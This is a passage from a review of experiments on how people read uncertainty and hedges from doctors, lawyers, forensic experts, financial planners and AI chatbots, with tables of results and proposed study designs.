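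This correction is possible only because Gaertig and Simmons reported where the guesses fell. No similar correction is possible for Marvin and the magazine-style comment, because the studies share no measure of how much other information people had. A crossed experiment would randomly assign people to receive the same forecasts from one adviser or the other, so guesses would fall outside the intervals about equally often for each.

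## Studies of medical advice

Some medical experiments study doctors who admit doubt and others study AI systems that do, but few include both. The audiences also differ, because patients usually can't check a diagnosis and have to judge the speaker, while a pharmacist who gets advice from an AI can look at the pill. Most of the "patients" in these experiments were members of the public imagining an illness.

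### Members of the public watching a doctor

The UK's General Medical Council tells doctors to explain to patients when they are uncertain about a diagnosis. Doctors don't always do so, partly because they don't want to worry patients. Cox, Hatfield and colleagues (2025), in *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, tested how people react when doctors express uncertainty. They showed each of 111 members of the public two videos, in random order, of a doctor discussing either a headache or a change in bowel habit. The doctor expressed a good deal of uncertainty about the diagnosis in one video and acknowledged none in the other. Participants rated each video on scales from 0 to 10.

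About 64% preferred the doctor who expressed more uncertainty, even though that video worried people more.

| Rating (0–10) | Change when the doctor expressed more uncertainty | 99% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Worry | +1.14 | 0.42 to 1.85 |
| Trust in the doctor | +0.17 | −0.30 to 0.65 |
| Doctor's competence | +0.35 | −0.06 to 0.77 |
| Likelihood of coming back if symptoms persisted | +0.31 | −0.23 to 0.84 |

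The result for trust is more informative than many null results because the interval excludes an average loss of more than about a third of a point. This doctor could therefore admit doubt while losing almost no trust on average. Individual reactions varied, though. One participant thought that words like "likely" and "unlikely" made the doctor more honest, while another thought that the offer of a further test showed a lack of confidence.

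But besides hedging, the uncertain doctor discussed other possible diagnoses, including cancer, and people who preferred that video most often said they wanted to be better informed. They might not have preferred a doctor who only added "probably". Cox and colleagues cite an earlier study in paediatrics in which explicit expressions of diagnostic uncertainty were associated with less trust and lower perceived competence. Research on official statistics suggests a possible reason for the difference between the two studies. Van der Bles and colleagues found that saying only that there was uncertainty lowered trust more than giving a range did.

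The rise in worry is also hard to interpret. People may have thought a serious illness was more likely, or they may have worried because the doctor had mentioned one. The researchers would have had to ask participants what probability the doctor's words implied to tell these explanations apart.

### Members of the public using an online cancer tool

In *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information*, Recchia, Moser and Freeman (2024) varied both the source and the expression of uncertainty. They asked people to imagine having kidney cancer and being shown an online tool by their doctor to help them choose between surgery and monitoring. The tool's estimates came from an algorithm. Some people saw no warning, some read that the true benefits "may be higher or lower" for them, and some read that the estimates were "less well tested" for people with their characteristics.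 The tool carried the logo of Cambridge University, the National Health Service or the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, or had no logo.

The two main experiments had 1,777 participants in the UK and 2,068 from an international sample. Neither found that the logo changed how the warning affected people's trust in the tool. A pilot with 879 people had found this interaction, but its attention check asked whether the tool had a logo, which was harder for people who hadn't seen one to answer correctly. The researchers excluded anyone who got it wrong, so the groups may no longer have been comparable. The interaction disappeared when they replaced the question.

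The warnings had little effect. In the UK experiment they made no significant difference to trust. In the international one, average trust in the tool was 5.08 without a warning and 4.95 with the warning that the estimates were less well tested. Recchia and colleagues conclude that organisations can be open about uncertainty without losing much trust, but that warnings like these aren't enough to make people treat a number with caution.

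Of these medical experiments, this one comes closest to the four-group design, and it had plenty of participants. Still, we can learn little from it about doctors and chatbots, because the warnings hardly lowered trust under any logo and every version was the same algorithm, shown by the same imaginary doctor. The logos also made little difference to trust in the tool, although people did notice them. In the international sample, those who saw the Cambridge logo said that the institutions behind the tool accounted for 23% of the weight they gave its information, compared with 17% for those who saw no logo.

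### Members of the public using an AI that hedged half its answers

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the main experiment on hedged medical answers from an AI. The researchers gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could look things up however they liked. All but one group also saw answers from a fictional "AI system A", based on real answers that Microsoft's Copilot had given in July 2023. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on four and wrong on four.

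One group saw answers from the AI with no hedges. For a second group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For a third, half began with a general hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge and kept the rest of each answer the same.

| | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with first-person hedges | AI with general hedges |
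|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Gave the right answer | 74% | 64% | 73% | 68% |

People who saw first-person hedges were significantly less confident in the AI than people who saw no hedges, agreed with it less and got more answers right. General hedges had effects in the same direction on all three measures, but these were not significant. People without the AI got the most answers right. Of this group, 93% searched the internet, while only 19% of people with the unhedged AI said they had based an answer on their own search.

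#### Right and wrong answers from the AI

Kim and colleagues then separated the questions that the AI got right, where people could answer correctly by agreeing with it, from those it got wrong, where they had to disagree.

| Share of people's answers that were right | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% |
| AI that never hedged | 89% | 33% |
| AI with first-person hedges: plain answers | 92% | 44% |
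| AI with first-person hedges: hedged answers | 89% | 52% |
| AI with general hedges: plain answers | 95% | 33% |
| AI with general hedges: hedged answers | 83% | 48% |

Hedging an answer reduced people's accuracy somewhat when the AI was right and increased it by more when the AI was wrong. This is surprising because the hedges were random, and under the odds formula uninformative hedges should have no effect.

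This is probably because a hedge also changes what people do before they decide. In the first-person group, people did their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Searching tends to confirm right answers and refute wrong ones, so even a meaningless hedge can help if it leads people to a better source.

Whether it helps on balance depends on how often the AI is right. If *a* is the share of its answers that are right, the figures for general hedges give:

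change in people's accuracy = −11.7 × *a* + 15.2 × (1 − *a*)

The net effect of general hedges on people's accuracy is positive only when the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. First-person hedges lowered accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 when it was wrong, so their threshold is about 74%. If an AI was right nine times in ten and hedged at random, general hedges would lower people's accuracy by about 9 points and first-person hedges by about 2. These rough estimates come from an exploratory analysis and assume that people would check a better AI's answers just as often. They suggest that hedging improved overall accuracy in this experiment because the AI was wrong half the time. People would do better with an AI that hedged mostly when it was wrong.

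#### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

The experiment is only weak evidence that an AI's first-person hedges reduce reliance more than general ones do, although it has a reputation for showing this. Agreement was 75% with first-person hedges and 78% with general ones, which is not a significant difference. Within each group, the general hedge had the larger effect on the answer it was attached to, lowering agreement from 85% to 71%. The first-person hedge lowered it from 80% to 73%, which was not a significant drop.

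The first-person hedges seem to have made people warier of the AI as a whole. When the AI gave a wrong answer with no hedge, people in the first-person group answered correctly 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the other two AI groups. They were also less willing to use the system again, scoring 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for the group that saw no hedges and 3.36 for the group that saw general ones. On this measure, the two kinds of hedge did differ significantly.

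People's explanations fit this reading. When asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 21% of people in the first-person group mentioned limitations of the AI, compared with 7% in the general group. People in the general group more often mentioned conflicting information or a hard question (52% compared with 41%). So "I'm not sure" may make the AI seem less reliable and lower belief in everything it says, while "It's not clear" may mainly lower belief in one answer. Juanchich and colleagues found a related effect with human speakers, whose choice between "I am" and "It is" changed what listeners thought a prediction was based on.

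The same answers give some evidence of why people thought the AI hedged. Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 102 thought the AI had been unable to answer the question properly, for example because it had found conflicting sources. Only a few suggested that it was avoiding liability, protecting its credibility or trying to seem human. Most people therefore took the hedges as real doubt, at least when they came from an unfamiliar system with no company's name on it.

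No participant in the experiment received the same answers from a doctor. A doctor who began half their answers with "I'm not sure, but it seems to me" might well have lost more goodwill than the AI did.

### Members of the public rating a chatbot's tone

A more recent study found that tentative wording had almost no effect. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, to rate 15 chatbot replies about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child with a high fever. The researchers judged ten of the replies accurate and five inaccurate. Eight had a confident tone and seven a tentative one. Participants rated each reply on a seven-point scale for whether the chatbot sounded confident and whether they would follow the advice.

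| Average rating of how confident the chatbot sounded | Confident tone | Tentative tone |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate advice | 5.39 | 5.33 |
| Inaccurate advice | 4.01 | 4.10 |

Denecke and Gabarron conclude that people saw the chatbot as confident regardless of phrasing. That fits the ratings for accurate replies, but inaccurate replies averaged about 4, the neutral point of the scale. Accuracy changed the average confidence rating by more than a point, while tone changed it by less than a tenth of a point. People may have found it hard to rate how sure the chatbot sounded without considering whether they agreed with it.

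At first sight this supports the idea that listeners expect confidence from an AI and pull its hedges up to match, as Colombatto and Fleming's experiments with silent agents might suggest. But the replies differed in many ways besides tone. The accurate ones form a pair for each health problem:

| Health problem | Confident tone | Tentative tone | Which reply had a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 5.23 | 5.40 | Both |
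| Rash | 4.82 | 5.71 | Tentative |
| Headache with disturbed vision | 5.43 | 5.09 | Confident |
| Heartburn | 5.63 | 5.54 | Tentative |
| Child with high fever | 5.84 | 4.90 | Confident |

Across these ten replies, tone is balanced over both health problems and disclaimers, so neither can easily explain why the two averages are so close. Within a pair, however, tone and disclaimer nearly always changed together. In three of the four pairs with a single disclaimer, participants found the reply with the disclaimer more confident. Disclaimers might make a chatbot seem more professional, or the replies with them might have given better advice. The study can't separate these explanations, because the two replies in a pair also recommended different things. Every participant also saw everything in the same order, with the confident reply always first among the accurate ones.

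A bigger problem is that the tones may not have differed much. An AI tool wrote the replies, and the researchers did not check whether people noticed the difference. One reply in the confident group begins "This could be a heart attack", which is a hedge. One in the tentative group says "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration", where "just" makes the chatbot sound quite sure that nothing is wrong. According to a language model's summary of their written comments, participants said that words such as "probably" and "maybe" reduced their confidence. The study is therefore weak evidence that people ignore an AI's hedges. It also had no doctor for comparison, so it can't show that people ignore hedges more when they come from an AI than from a person.

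The results for disclaimers have a similar problem. The share of people who would seek a second opinion ranged from about 50% to 89% for replies with a disclaimer and from about 41% to nearly 90% for replies without one. But six of the ten accurate replies had a disclaimer, compared with only one of the five inaccurate replies. People had more reason to want a second opinion about bad advice, so the differences in accuracy could easily have hidden an effect of the disclaimers.

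### Clinicians using an AI that shows its uncertainty

Some clinicians trust an AI more when it shows its uncertainty. Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, asked 30 American pharmacists to check whether photographs of filled pill bottles showed the right drug. In 100 trials, an AI recommended accepting or rejecting each bottle and was right 82% of the time. Half the pharmacists also saw a coloured chart of how certain the AI was. After every trial, the pharmacists learned what was in the bottle and rated their trust in the AI.

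By the last trial, the pharmacists with the chart trusted the AI more than those without it (p = 0.04). The researchers used a one-tailed test, which can detect only a rise in trust. The usual two-tailed test would have given a p-value of about 0.07. Trust averaged over all 100 trials was 77 out of 100 with the chart and 70 without it, not a significant difference.

The chart mostly showed certainty, so it doesn't follow that admitting doubt raised the pharmacists' trust. In the 60 trials in which the AI correctly approved a bottle, the chart was a solid green bar, and trust rose more with the chart than without it. In the 22 trials in which the AI correctly rejected a bottle, 16 of the charts showed a spread of colours. Trust then fell among pharmacists who saw the chart and rose among those who didn't, even though the AI had caught a real mistake. One pharmacist reported being "even less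 trusting" after seeing a varied chart.

Trust fell furthest when the AI approved the wrong drug while its chart showed high certainty. This matches experiments on witnesses and on the trivia agent Marvin, in which a confident mistake reduced trust more than a hesitant one. However, each pharmacist saw only two such errors, and the researchers did not analyse whether the chart helped pharmacists catch them.

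*Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* reports a similar result for physicians. Nine physicians rated their trust in an AI's outlines of diseased tissue on scans at 3.8 out of 5 when they had information about its uncertainty and 3.2 when they didn't. Trust increased more among the most junior physicians, from 2.8 to 3.7. With the uncertainty information, the nine physicians also reviewed each scan about seven seconds faster. Greater trust and speed are welcome only if physicians still notice the AI's mistakes, which trust ratings don't measure.

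These displays let clinicians compare doubtful cases with clear ones, and the clinicians could also inspect the pill or scan themselves. Someone who reads "I'm not sure, but" from a chatbot can do neither. The difference between the pharmacists and the search engine users therefore doesn't show that clinicians welcome an AI's hedges and patients don't.

### Patients who hear from both a doctor and an AI

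An AI can also make a doctor's advice seem less certain even when neither of them hedges. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When AI Disagrees* with 135 American adults. Each had a short online therapy session about everyday stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed.

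Tutella (2026) reports in *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* that agreement made Dr. Alex's recommendation more credible. Disagreement increased perceived medical uncertainty and made the doctor seem lazier. These effects appeared only among people who found Dr. Alex human-like. The effect on perceived uncertainty was especially strong among people who believed machines are more accurate and objective than humans.

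That last result suggests that perceived reliability matters here as it does for hedges, since people who think highly of machines have more reason to doubt a doctor when a machine disagrees. But the experiment didn't test a second opinion from another doctor, which might have raised just as much doubt, or more. The researchers also didn't assign how human-like Dr. Alex seemed to each participant, so people who found Dr. Alex human-like may have differed in other ways, such as how seriously they took the session.

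In an interview reported in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, a participant with stomach pain had suspected a virus. After an AI and a physician both blamed recent meals, the participant became more willing to accept the diagnosis and trusted the doctor more. Agreement between two sources should increase confidence if they reached their views independently, but the AI and the physician may not have done so if the patient gave both the same incomplete account of the symptoms.

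Patients may also react differently to an AI's uncertainty when someone explains it. *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care* describes a randomised trial of surgical patients. Some received a structured explanation that information from an AI may be general or uncertain and that professionals remain responsible for interpreting it. The others received only supportive conversation. The explanation lowered patients' uncertainty about AI-related information and increased their trust in the clinical team. The trial can't show the effect of admitting uncertainty alone, because the explanation also reassured patients that professionals were in charge.

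### Comparisons of medical sources without hedges

Studies comparing human and AI sources of medical advice mostly find that people start with less trust in the AI. MDLinx's *Study shows people place little trust in medical advice* (2024) reports that people rated advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they believed an AI was involved, even if they could assume that a doctor had used the AI as an aid. In *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend*, distrust was lowest for a human doctor, higher for a doctor with an AI and highest for an AI alone. *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust* found that trust was highest when a doctor explicitly declined to use AI.

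The preference for human advice depends on knowing the source. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) reports that people considered AI answers as valid as doctors' answers, including some AI answers that were inaccurate. They could tell whether AI or a doctor had written an answer only about half the time, and they were as confident when they guessed wrong as when they guessed right. One participant in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* said that an AI label made them "view the information more critically" than if a human professional had written it.

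If that is typical, a hedge might lower people's confidence in an answer more when it is labeled as coming from an AI, because they are already looking for problems, or it might lower it less, because they already doubt the answer and have less confidence to lose.

Two experiments have varied both the source and the content of medical advice. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* describes one in which 1,502 American adults read health advice from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. They trusted the human nurse more, but their trust depended most on how intuitive the advice was. In the other, physicians diagnosed chest X-rays using advice labeled as coming from an AI or an experienced radiologist. According to *Would Your Doctor Take AI's Advice?*, accurate advice improved their diagnoses whatever its labeled source, while inaccurate advice led 27% of radiologists and 41%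 of less experienced physicians to a wrong diagnosis.

Neither experiment compared hedged advice with plain advice. Medical research therefore offers separate evidence about how people respond to uncertainty from doctors and from AI systems, but it doesn't directly test whether they read the same hedged diagnosis differently depending on its source. Repeating the nurse experiment with the four-group design would test this. Because people suspect doctors of softening bad news, the experiment should include a serious illness as well as a mild one.

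A study comparing the effect of an AI's hedge with that of a doctor's would have to be large. In Kim and colleagues' search-engine experiment, a first-person hedge lowered confidence in an answer by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. If a doctor's hedge lowered it by half as much, and ratings had a standard deviation of one point, detecting that 0.22-point difference with 80% power would take about 650 people in each of the four groups, or 2,600 altogether. This assumes that each person rated a single diagnosis.

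## Studies of legal, financial and scientific advice

Unlike patients, who may eventually learn whether a diagnosis was right, jurors rarely find out whether a forensic expert was right, so they depend heavily on how they interpret the expert's words.

### Forensic experts and "weak support"

Some forensic scientists try to fix the meaning of their words in advance, with a scale that ties each phrase to a range of likelihood ratios. This is the same kind of fraction that measures how informative a hedge is in the odds formula. Here it might be how many times more likely the findings are if the defendant's shoe left a print than if another shoe did. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, give an example of such a scale:

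| Likelihood ratio | What the expert says the findings provide |
|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | Weak support |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate support |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong support |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong support |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Very strong support |
| Over 1,000,000 | Extremely strong support |

The ranges are arbitrary, and other scales use different ones. "Weak support" also differs from "probably" because it describes the evidence, not the conclusion. But even weak support should make a claim more likely. If a juror thinks there is a 50% chance that the defendant left the print, and the findings are 4.5 times as likely if he did as if he didn't, the juror's belief should rise to 4.5 / 5.5 = 82%.

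Mock jurors sometimes thought a defendant less guilty after reading weak evidence of his guilt. In *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013) gave 494 people a summary of a theft trial in which an expert described the strength of incriminating evidence in either numbers or words. According to *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, an article from NASW, an association of science writers, people who read a ratio of 4.5 thought the defendant slightly more guilty than before, while those who read the equivalent words, "weak or limited", thought him less guilty. Martire and colleagues call this the "weak evidence effect".

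In a second experiment, with 411 people, Martire and colleagues also tested evidence that favoured the defendant, but the effect appeared only for evidence against him. They think jurors' expectations explain this better than a confusion between evidence and conclusions. Jurors presumably expect a prosecution to bring strong evidence, so when its expert offers only weak support, they may conclude that there was nothing better to find. If they were instead taking "weak support for guilt" to mean that guilt is unlikely, they should also take weak support for innocence as a reason to convict.

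People are less likely to misread a weak phrase when they can see the rest of the scale. Morrison and colleagues describe a later experiment with 404 people and a burglary trial. Of those who read only the weak phrase, 64% treated it as evidence for the other side, compared with 32% of those who also saw the whole scale with its numbers and 13% of those who read a number instead of a phrase.

If expectations cause the effect, it could be stronger for an AI. Colombatto and Fleming found that people often expect more confidence from an algorithm than from a person. Someone who assumes that a chatbot would find any strong evidence that exists might read "there is limited evidence that your landlord broke the law" as a sign that the landlord did nothing wrong. The forensic experiments didn't test this, because they compared phrases and numbers. A test would need to attribute the same phrase to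 a human examiner and to an AI.

Some of these studies varied the kind of evidence, which is the closest they came to varying the source. In an experiment by Thompson and Newman, reviewed by Morrison and colleagues, people gave the odds of guilt after reading about either DNA or a footwear mark. "Extremely strong" support had more effect than "moderately strong" support when the evidence was DNA, but not when it was footwear. Morrison and colleagues suggest that people may think there is a limit to how strong footwear evidence can be, whatever an expert calls it. This doesn't fully explain the result, because people did respond to differences in footwear evidence when the expert gave the chance of a random match. Similarly, people who doubt that a chatbot can know much about the law might give its "almost certainly" little more weight than its "probably".

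In most of these experiments, people also gave strong evidence far less weight than Bayes' rule requires. They often changed their estimates less after a likelihood ratio of a million than they should have after a ratio of ten, whether the expert used numbers or words. Part of that gap may come from the questions, because in several experiments people were asked about guilt, and a juror can accept that the defendant left the print and still doubt that he committed the crime.

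### Legal advice from lawyers and from ChatGPT

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) gave 100 people in the UK advice on 18 problems with traffic, planning or property law. In one problem, a landlord had allowed a tenant to keep a dog and then threatened to evict the tenant for keeping it. ChatGPT-4o wrote half of the advice each person read, and lawyers wrote the other half. Participants rated how confident they would feel acting on the advice, from 1 to 9.

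| | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who didn't know the author | 7.23 | 6.74 | 0.49 |
| Participants who knew the author | 7.42 | 7.30 | 0.12 (not significant) |

People who didn't know the author preferred ChatGPT's advice, and so did 78 new participants (7.08 against 6.82). When participants knew the author, scores were 0.56 points higher for the lawyers' advice and 0.19 points higher for ChatGPT's. The 0.37-point difference between those increases is an interaction between the text and the disclosure of its author, not between a source and a hedge. The evidence for this interaction is also weak (p = 0.04, and a Bayesian analysis only slightly favoured it).

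All the labels were accurate, so nobody read a lawyer's text labelled as ChatGPT's. People who saw no label could still get some idea of the author from the text. When 110 other people tried to tell the two kinds of text apart, they had a 59% chance of ranking a lawyer's text as more lawyer-like than one by ChatGPT, compared with 50% for guessing.

Schneiders and colleagues chose not to match the lawyers' and ChatGPT's texts closely, because they wanted the advice to be realistic. The lawyers' advice averaged 170 words and ChatGPT's 124, and ChatGPT's scored as harder to read. They didn't control how certain the advice sounded either. They point out that lawyers often hedge to protect their reputation and licence and to avoid being sued for negligence, while language models often sound overconfident.

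That might explain why people preferred ChatGPT's advice, but the published examples are mixed. In the dog case, both hedged. The lawyer warned that one argument would be hard to make, and ChatGPT wrote that the landlord's earlier consent "could" change the contract. In a dispute over a fence, the lawyer was more definite than ChatGPT about the homeowner's rights, saying that a fence meeting the height rules needed no planning permission, apart from exceptions such as conservation areas. ChatGPT advised complying with the council, which had refused permission.

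Nobody checked the accuracy of the advice, so the ratings can't show whether people were right to feel confident. One question about a traffic ticket mentioned a "Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT repeated that name, while the lawyer wrote "I presume" and named the Act that the ticket probably referred to. A reader who took "I presume" as a sign of a worse answer would have rated the lawyer's answer lower, even though the lawyer had considered the question more carefully.

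A search found no newer legal experiments that vary both the source and the hedge. Opinion surveys are no substitute. One respondent in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) would never rely on AI in a legal dispute, yet the people who knew that ChatGPT had written the advice gave it an average of 7.42 out of 9. The texts Schneiders and colleagues collected would be a good starting point for an experiment. Researchers could take the lawyer's paragraph about the dog, delete from half of the copies the warning that the argument is hard to make, and tell some readers of each version that a lawyer wrote it and others that an AI did.

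### Financial advice under the wrong name

A financial experiment did put advice under the wrong name. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, asked 285 American adults to rate advice on decisions such as whether to pay off a credit card or buy a laptop. (Their *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) analyses the same 285 people, so the two papers count as one experiment.)

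The researchers had an OpenAI model write advice on eight decisions in the neutral, impersonal style of an AI assistant. They then rewrote it in two other styles. The "certified financial planner" version was measured and weighed trade-offs, and the "online community" version was chatty and drew on personal experience. The facts, figures, core reasoning and recommendation stayed the same. Each participant rated four pieces of advice on seven-point scales. A hundred participants saw correct source labels, 92 saw no labels and 93 saw wrong ones.

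The wrong labels make it possible to separate the effect of the writing from the effect of the name above it. Suppose that the planner's style adds S points to a rating, compared with the AI's style, and that the planner's label adds L points, compared with the AI's label:

planner's text labelled planner − AI's text labelled AI = S + L

planner's text labelled AI − AI's text labelled planner = S − L

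In an invented example, if the planner's text is ahead by 0.5 points under the correct labels and by 0.1 under the swapped ones, then the text contributes 0.3 points (S) and the label 0.2 (L). A researcher who used only the correct labels would see only the combined 0.5. The calculation assumes that a label adds the same amount to every text, which the researchers could check because they also had the other combinations.

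The style of the advice affected people's ratings even when the advice had no label. The table shows the differences, in standard deviations, between styles across all the labels.

| | Trust | Intended reliance | Acknowledges risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's style compared with AI's | +0.24 | +0.23 | −0.10 (not significant) |
| Online community's style compared with AI's | +0.05 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) | −0.17 |
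| Planner's style compared with online community's | +0.19 | +0.17 | +0.07 (not significant) |

The labels had less effect. The planner's label raised intended reliance by 0.21 standard deviations compared with no label, but its effect on trust (0.18) was not significant. None of the labels significantly changed how well the advice seemed to acknowledge risks. The AI label also did not significantly change how clear, safe or knowledgeable the advice seemed.

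*Trustworthy FinAInce* found no sign that the effect of a style depended on the label, whether for trust (p = 0.96), intended reliance (p = 0.90) or acknowledgement of risk (p = 0.29). The earlier paper, which compares correct, missing and wrong labels, reports two significant interactions out of 40 tested, about as many as expected by chance. In exploratory comparisons, some differences between styles looked largest under the AI label, and the paper suggests that this label makes people read more critically. If so, a hedge might stand out more when it comes from an AI, but the overall tests don't support that idea.

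This is the best evidence from these fields that people respond similarly to the same writing style whether they think it comes from a human expert or an AI, but it doesn't settle the question about hedges. Each style combined tone, structure and reasoning, so Kapadia and colleagues can't isolate the effect of any one of them. They also didn't vary the stated likelihood of an outcome, as Nakamura and Kimura did with their stock forecasts. People might well respond to "probably" differently under the two labels even if their ratings of a whole style don't show it.

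Participants rated the AI's style higher than the online community's for acknowledging risks, but they trusted the two about equally. After the researchers controlled for the other ratings, including overall quality, participants did not trust advice significantly more when it seemed to acknowledge risks. Yet when they ranked all three styles for another decision, 51% said that acknowledgement of risks had influenced them, while only 7% said that the source had. People may value an honest account of the risks without trusting the advice more for it, or they may not know what influenced them.

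### A disclaimer about sunscreen advice

Scientific advice from a chatbot often comes with a disclaimer. In October 2023, researchers in Germany tested one such disclaimer on 508 people. Participants imagined that a friend wanted to know about nanoparticles in sunscreen, and read a conversation on the subject with a fictional chatbot called ChatAI. Half first read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality.

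The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. Both differences were only about an eighth of a standard deviation. The disclaimer made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but by less than the researchers had decided in advance to count as meaningful.

Many participants may not have taken in the disclaimer, since 55% failed a question about what they had been told about the chatbot's data. Excluding them didn't produce a significant effect, but the remaining group of about 230 was too small to detect a small one. The disclaimer was also very general, and participants may have already suspected everything in it. Because everything the chatbot said was correct, the experiment can't show whether the disclaimer would have helped anyone catch a mistake.

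In February 2024, the same researchers gave 1,059 other people the same information from either ChatAI or a human scientist, "Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt". Participants rated the scientist as more objective and more trustworthy (5.64 against 5.11 on a seven-point scale), and the scientist's information as more credible (5.38 against 4.96). The gap in trustworthiness was about half a standard deviation, more than three times the effect of the disclaimer. The researchers had expected people to trust the chatbot more, because they thought machines would seem unbiased.

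Together, the two experiments tested a chatbot with a warning, a chatbot without one and a scientist without one. Neither included the fourth combination needed to compare the two, a scientist whose answers came with a warning that his sources might be poor. People are used to such warnings from chatbots, so the same words might have done a scientist much more harm.

### Why a disclaimer differs from a hedge on one answer

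A disclaimer appears with right and wrong answers alike, so its likelihood ratio in the odds formula is 1. It can still make a reader think the chatbot is less reliable, but only if they had thought it more reliable than the disclaimer suggests, and probably only the first time they read the disclaimer.

Suppose an AI gets 80 out of 100 questions right and a reader expects it to get 90 right. A perfectly effective disclaimer would lower the reader's belief in every answer to 80%. That is correct on average, but the reader still wouldn't know which 20 answers to doubt. Suppose instead that the AI hedges 15 of its wrong answers and 8 of its right ones. A reader who has learned this should give a hedged answer a 35% chance of being right (8 out of 23) and an unhedged one a 94% chance (72 out of 77).

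An experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that the effect of hedging depends heavily on which answers are hedged. When the researchers hedged every wrong answer and no right ones, people accepted 34% of the wrong answers, compared with 59% when the AI didn't hedge. Acceptance of right answers barely changed (74% compared with 79%). A disclaimer would have applied to right and wrong answers alike, so it could have produced this pattern only by luck.

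The hedges also lowered people's ratings of the AI's confidence by 50 points, but their estimates of how likely it was to be correct fell by only 17. People evidently noticed the doubt but still put some trust in the answer. Measuring only how confident people thought the AI was would have greatly overstated the hedges' effect on belief.

In another version, the AI placed the hedges itself, using a measure of its own uncertainty, and 69% of the answers it hedged were wrong. People accepted fewer of these wrong answers (41%, down from 57%). But they also accepted fewer of the right answers it hedged by mistake (49%, down from 87%), and slightly more of the wrong answers it failed to hedge (62%, compared with 56%). None of these differences was statistically significant, so their sizes are uncertain. The direction makes sense, though, because a hedge can mislead people about a particular answer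 and a disclaimer can't.

Neither experiment directly compared a disclaimer with a hedge. Researchers could do this with the sunscreen conversation by adding the general warning for one group and hedging only the least certain claim for another. If the hedge works as it should, belief in that claim should fall while belief in the rest stays the same.

### Stakes, checking and responsibility

The fields differ in what is at stake and for whom, which could change how people read a hedge. A juror's decision can send someone else to prison, and a client may lose their own home. The sunscreen question carried little personal risk, and participants didn't think it very important. None of the participants in these experiments faced the consequences of their answers, but high-stakes decisions in the financial experiment still made the advice seem riskier or more misleading by 0.44 standard deviations.

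Some answers are also easier to check than others, since a client can ask another lawyer but a juror can't re-examine a shoeprint. Kapadia and colleagues distinguished decisions with a standard answer, such as whether to pay off high-interest debt, from decisions that depend on preference, such as whether to share a flat. Advice on the first kind raised less concern about safety (by 0.29 standard deviations). It also seemed to acknowledge fewer risks, perhaps because there were fewer to mention. The comparison is rough because the study used only one scenario for each combination of stakes, uncertainty and ease of checking. Still, it suggests that researchers should compare an AI's hedge with an expert's on both kinds of question. When people can check an answer, a hedge may just lead them to consult another source, whether it comes from an AI or an expert.

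An adviser's legal and professional responsibility is harder to separate from whether the adviser is a human or an AI. A client can sue a negligent lawyer, so the client may read the lawyer's "probably" as self-protection. ChatGPT has no licence to lose, so the same client might read its "probably" as real doubt. The AI's hedge would then lower the client's belief in the advice more than the lawyer's would, unless the client suspected that OpenAI was protecting itself too.

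But a person can be responsible for advice that an AI wrote. According to Kapadia and colleagues, the finance company SoFi had its human planners help evaluate the answers of its AI adviser, Coach. An experiment could use a similar arrangement and tell some participants that a lawyer had approved the AI's answer and would be liable for mistakes. If the AI's "probably" then had the same effect as a lawyer's, responsibility would explain the difference better than any belief about how machines talk.

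## Measurements of what models and people mean by the same words

Reading an AI's "likely" exactly as one would read a doctor's is a mistake only if the two deserve different amounts of belief. Experiments on readers can't show whether they do, so researchers also need to measure the speakers. They have measured three things that are easy to confuse.

Suppose a chatbot tells many patients that their infection is "likely" viral. If a researcher asks the model what probability "likely" stands for, it might answer 80%. If the researcher enters one patient's symptoms repeatedly, nine answers in ten might be "viral", which suggests an internal confidence of about 90%. If the researcher follows up all the patients who were told "likely", perhaps only half of them have a virus. These numbers are invented, but a single model could produce all three.

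### A reader who hears 65%

Only the last number, the share of "likely" answers that are right, shows whether readers trust the model too much:

error in trust = reader's belief after the hedge − share of such answers that are right

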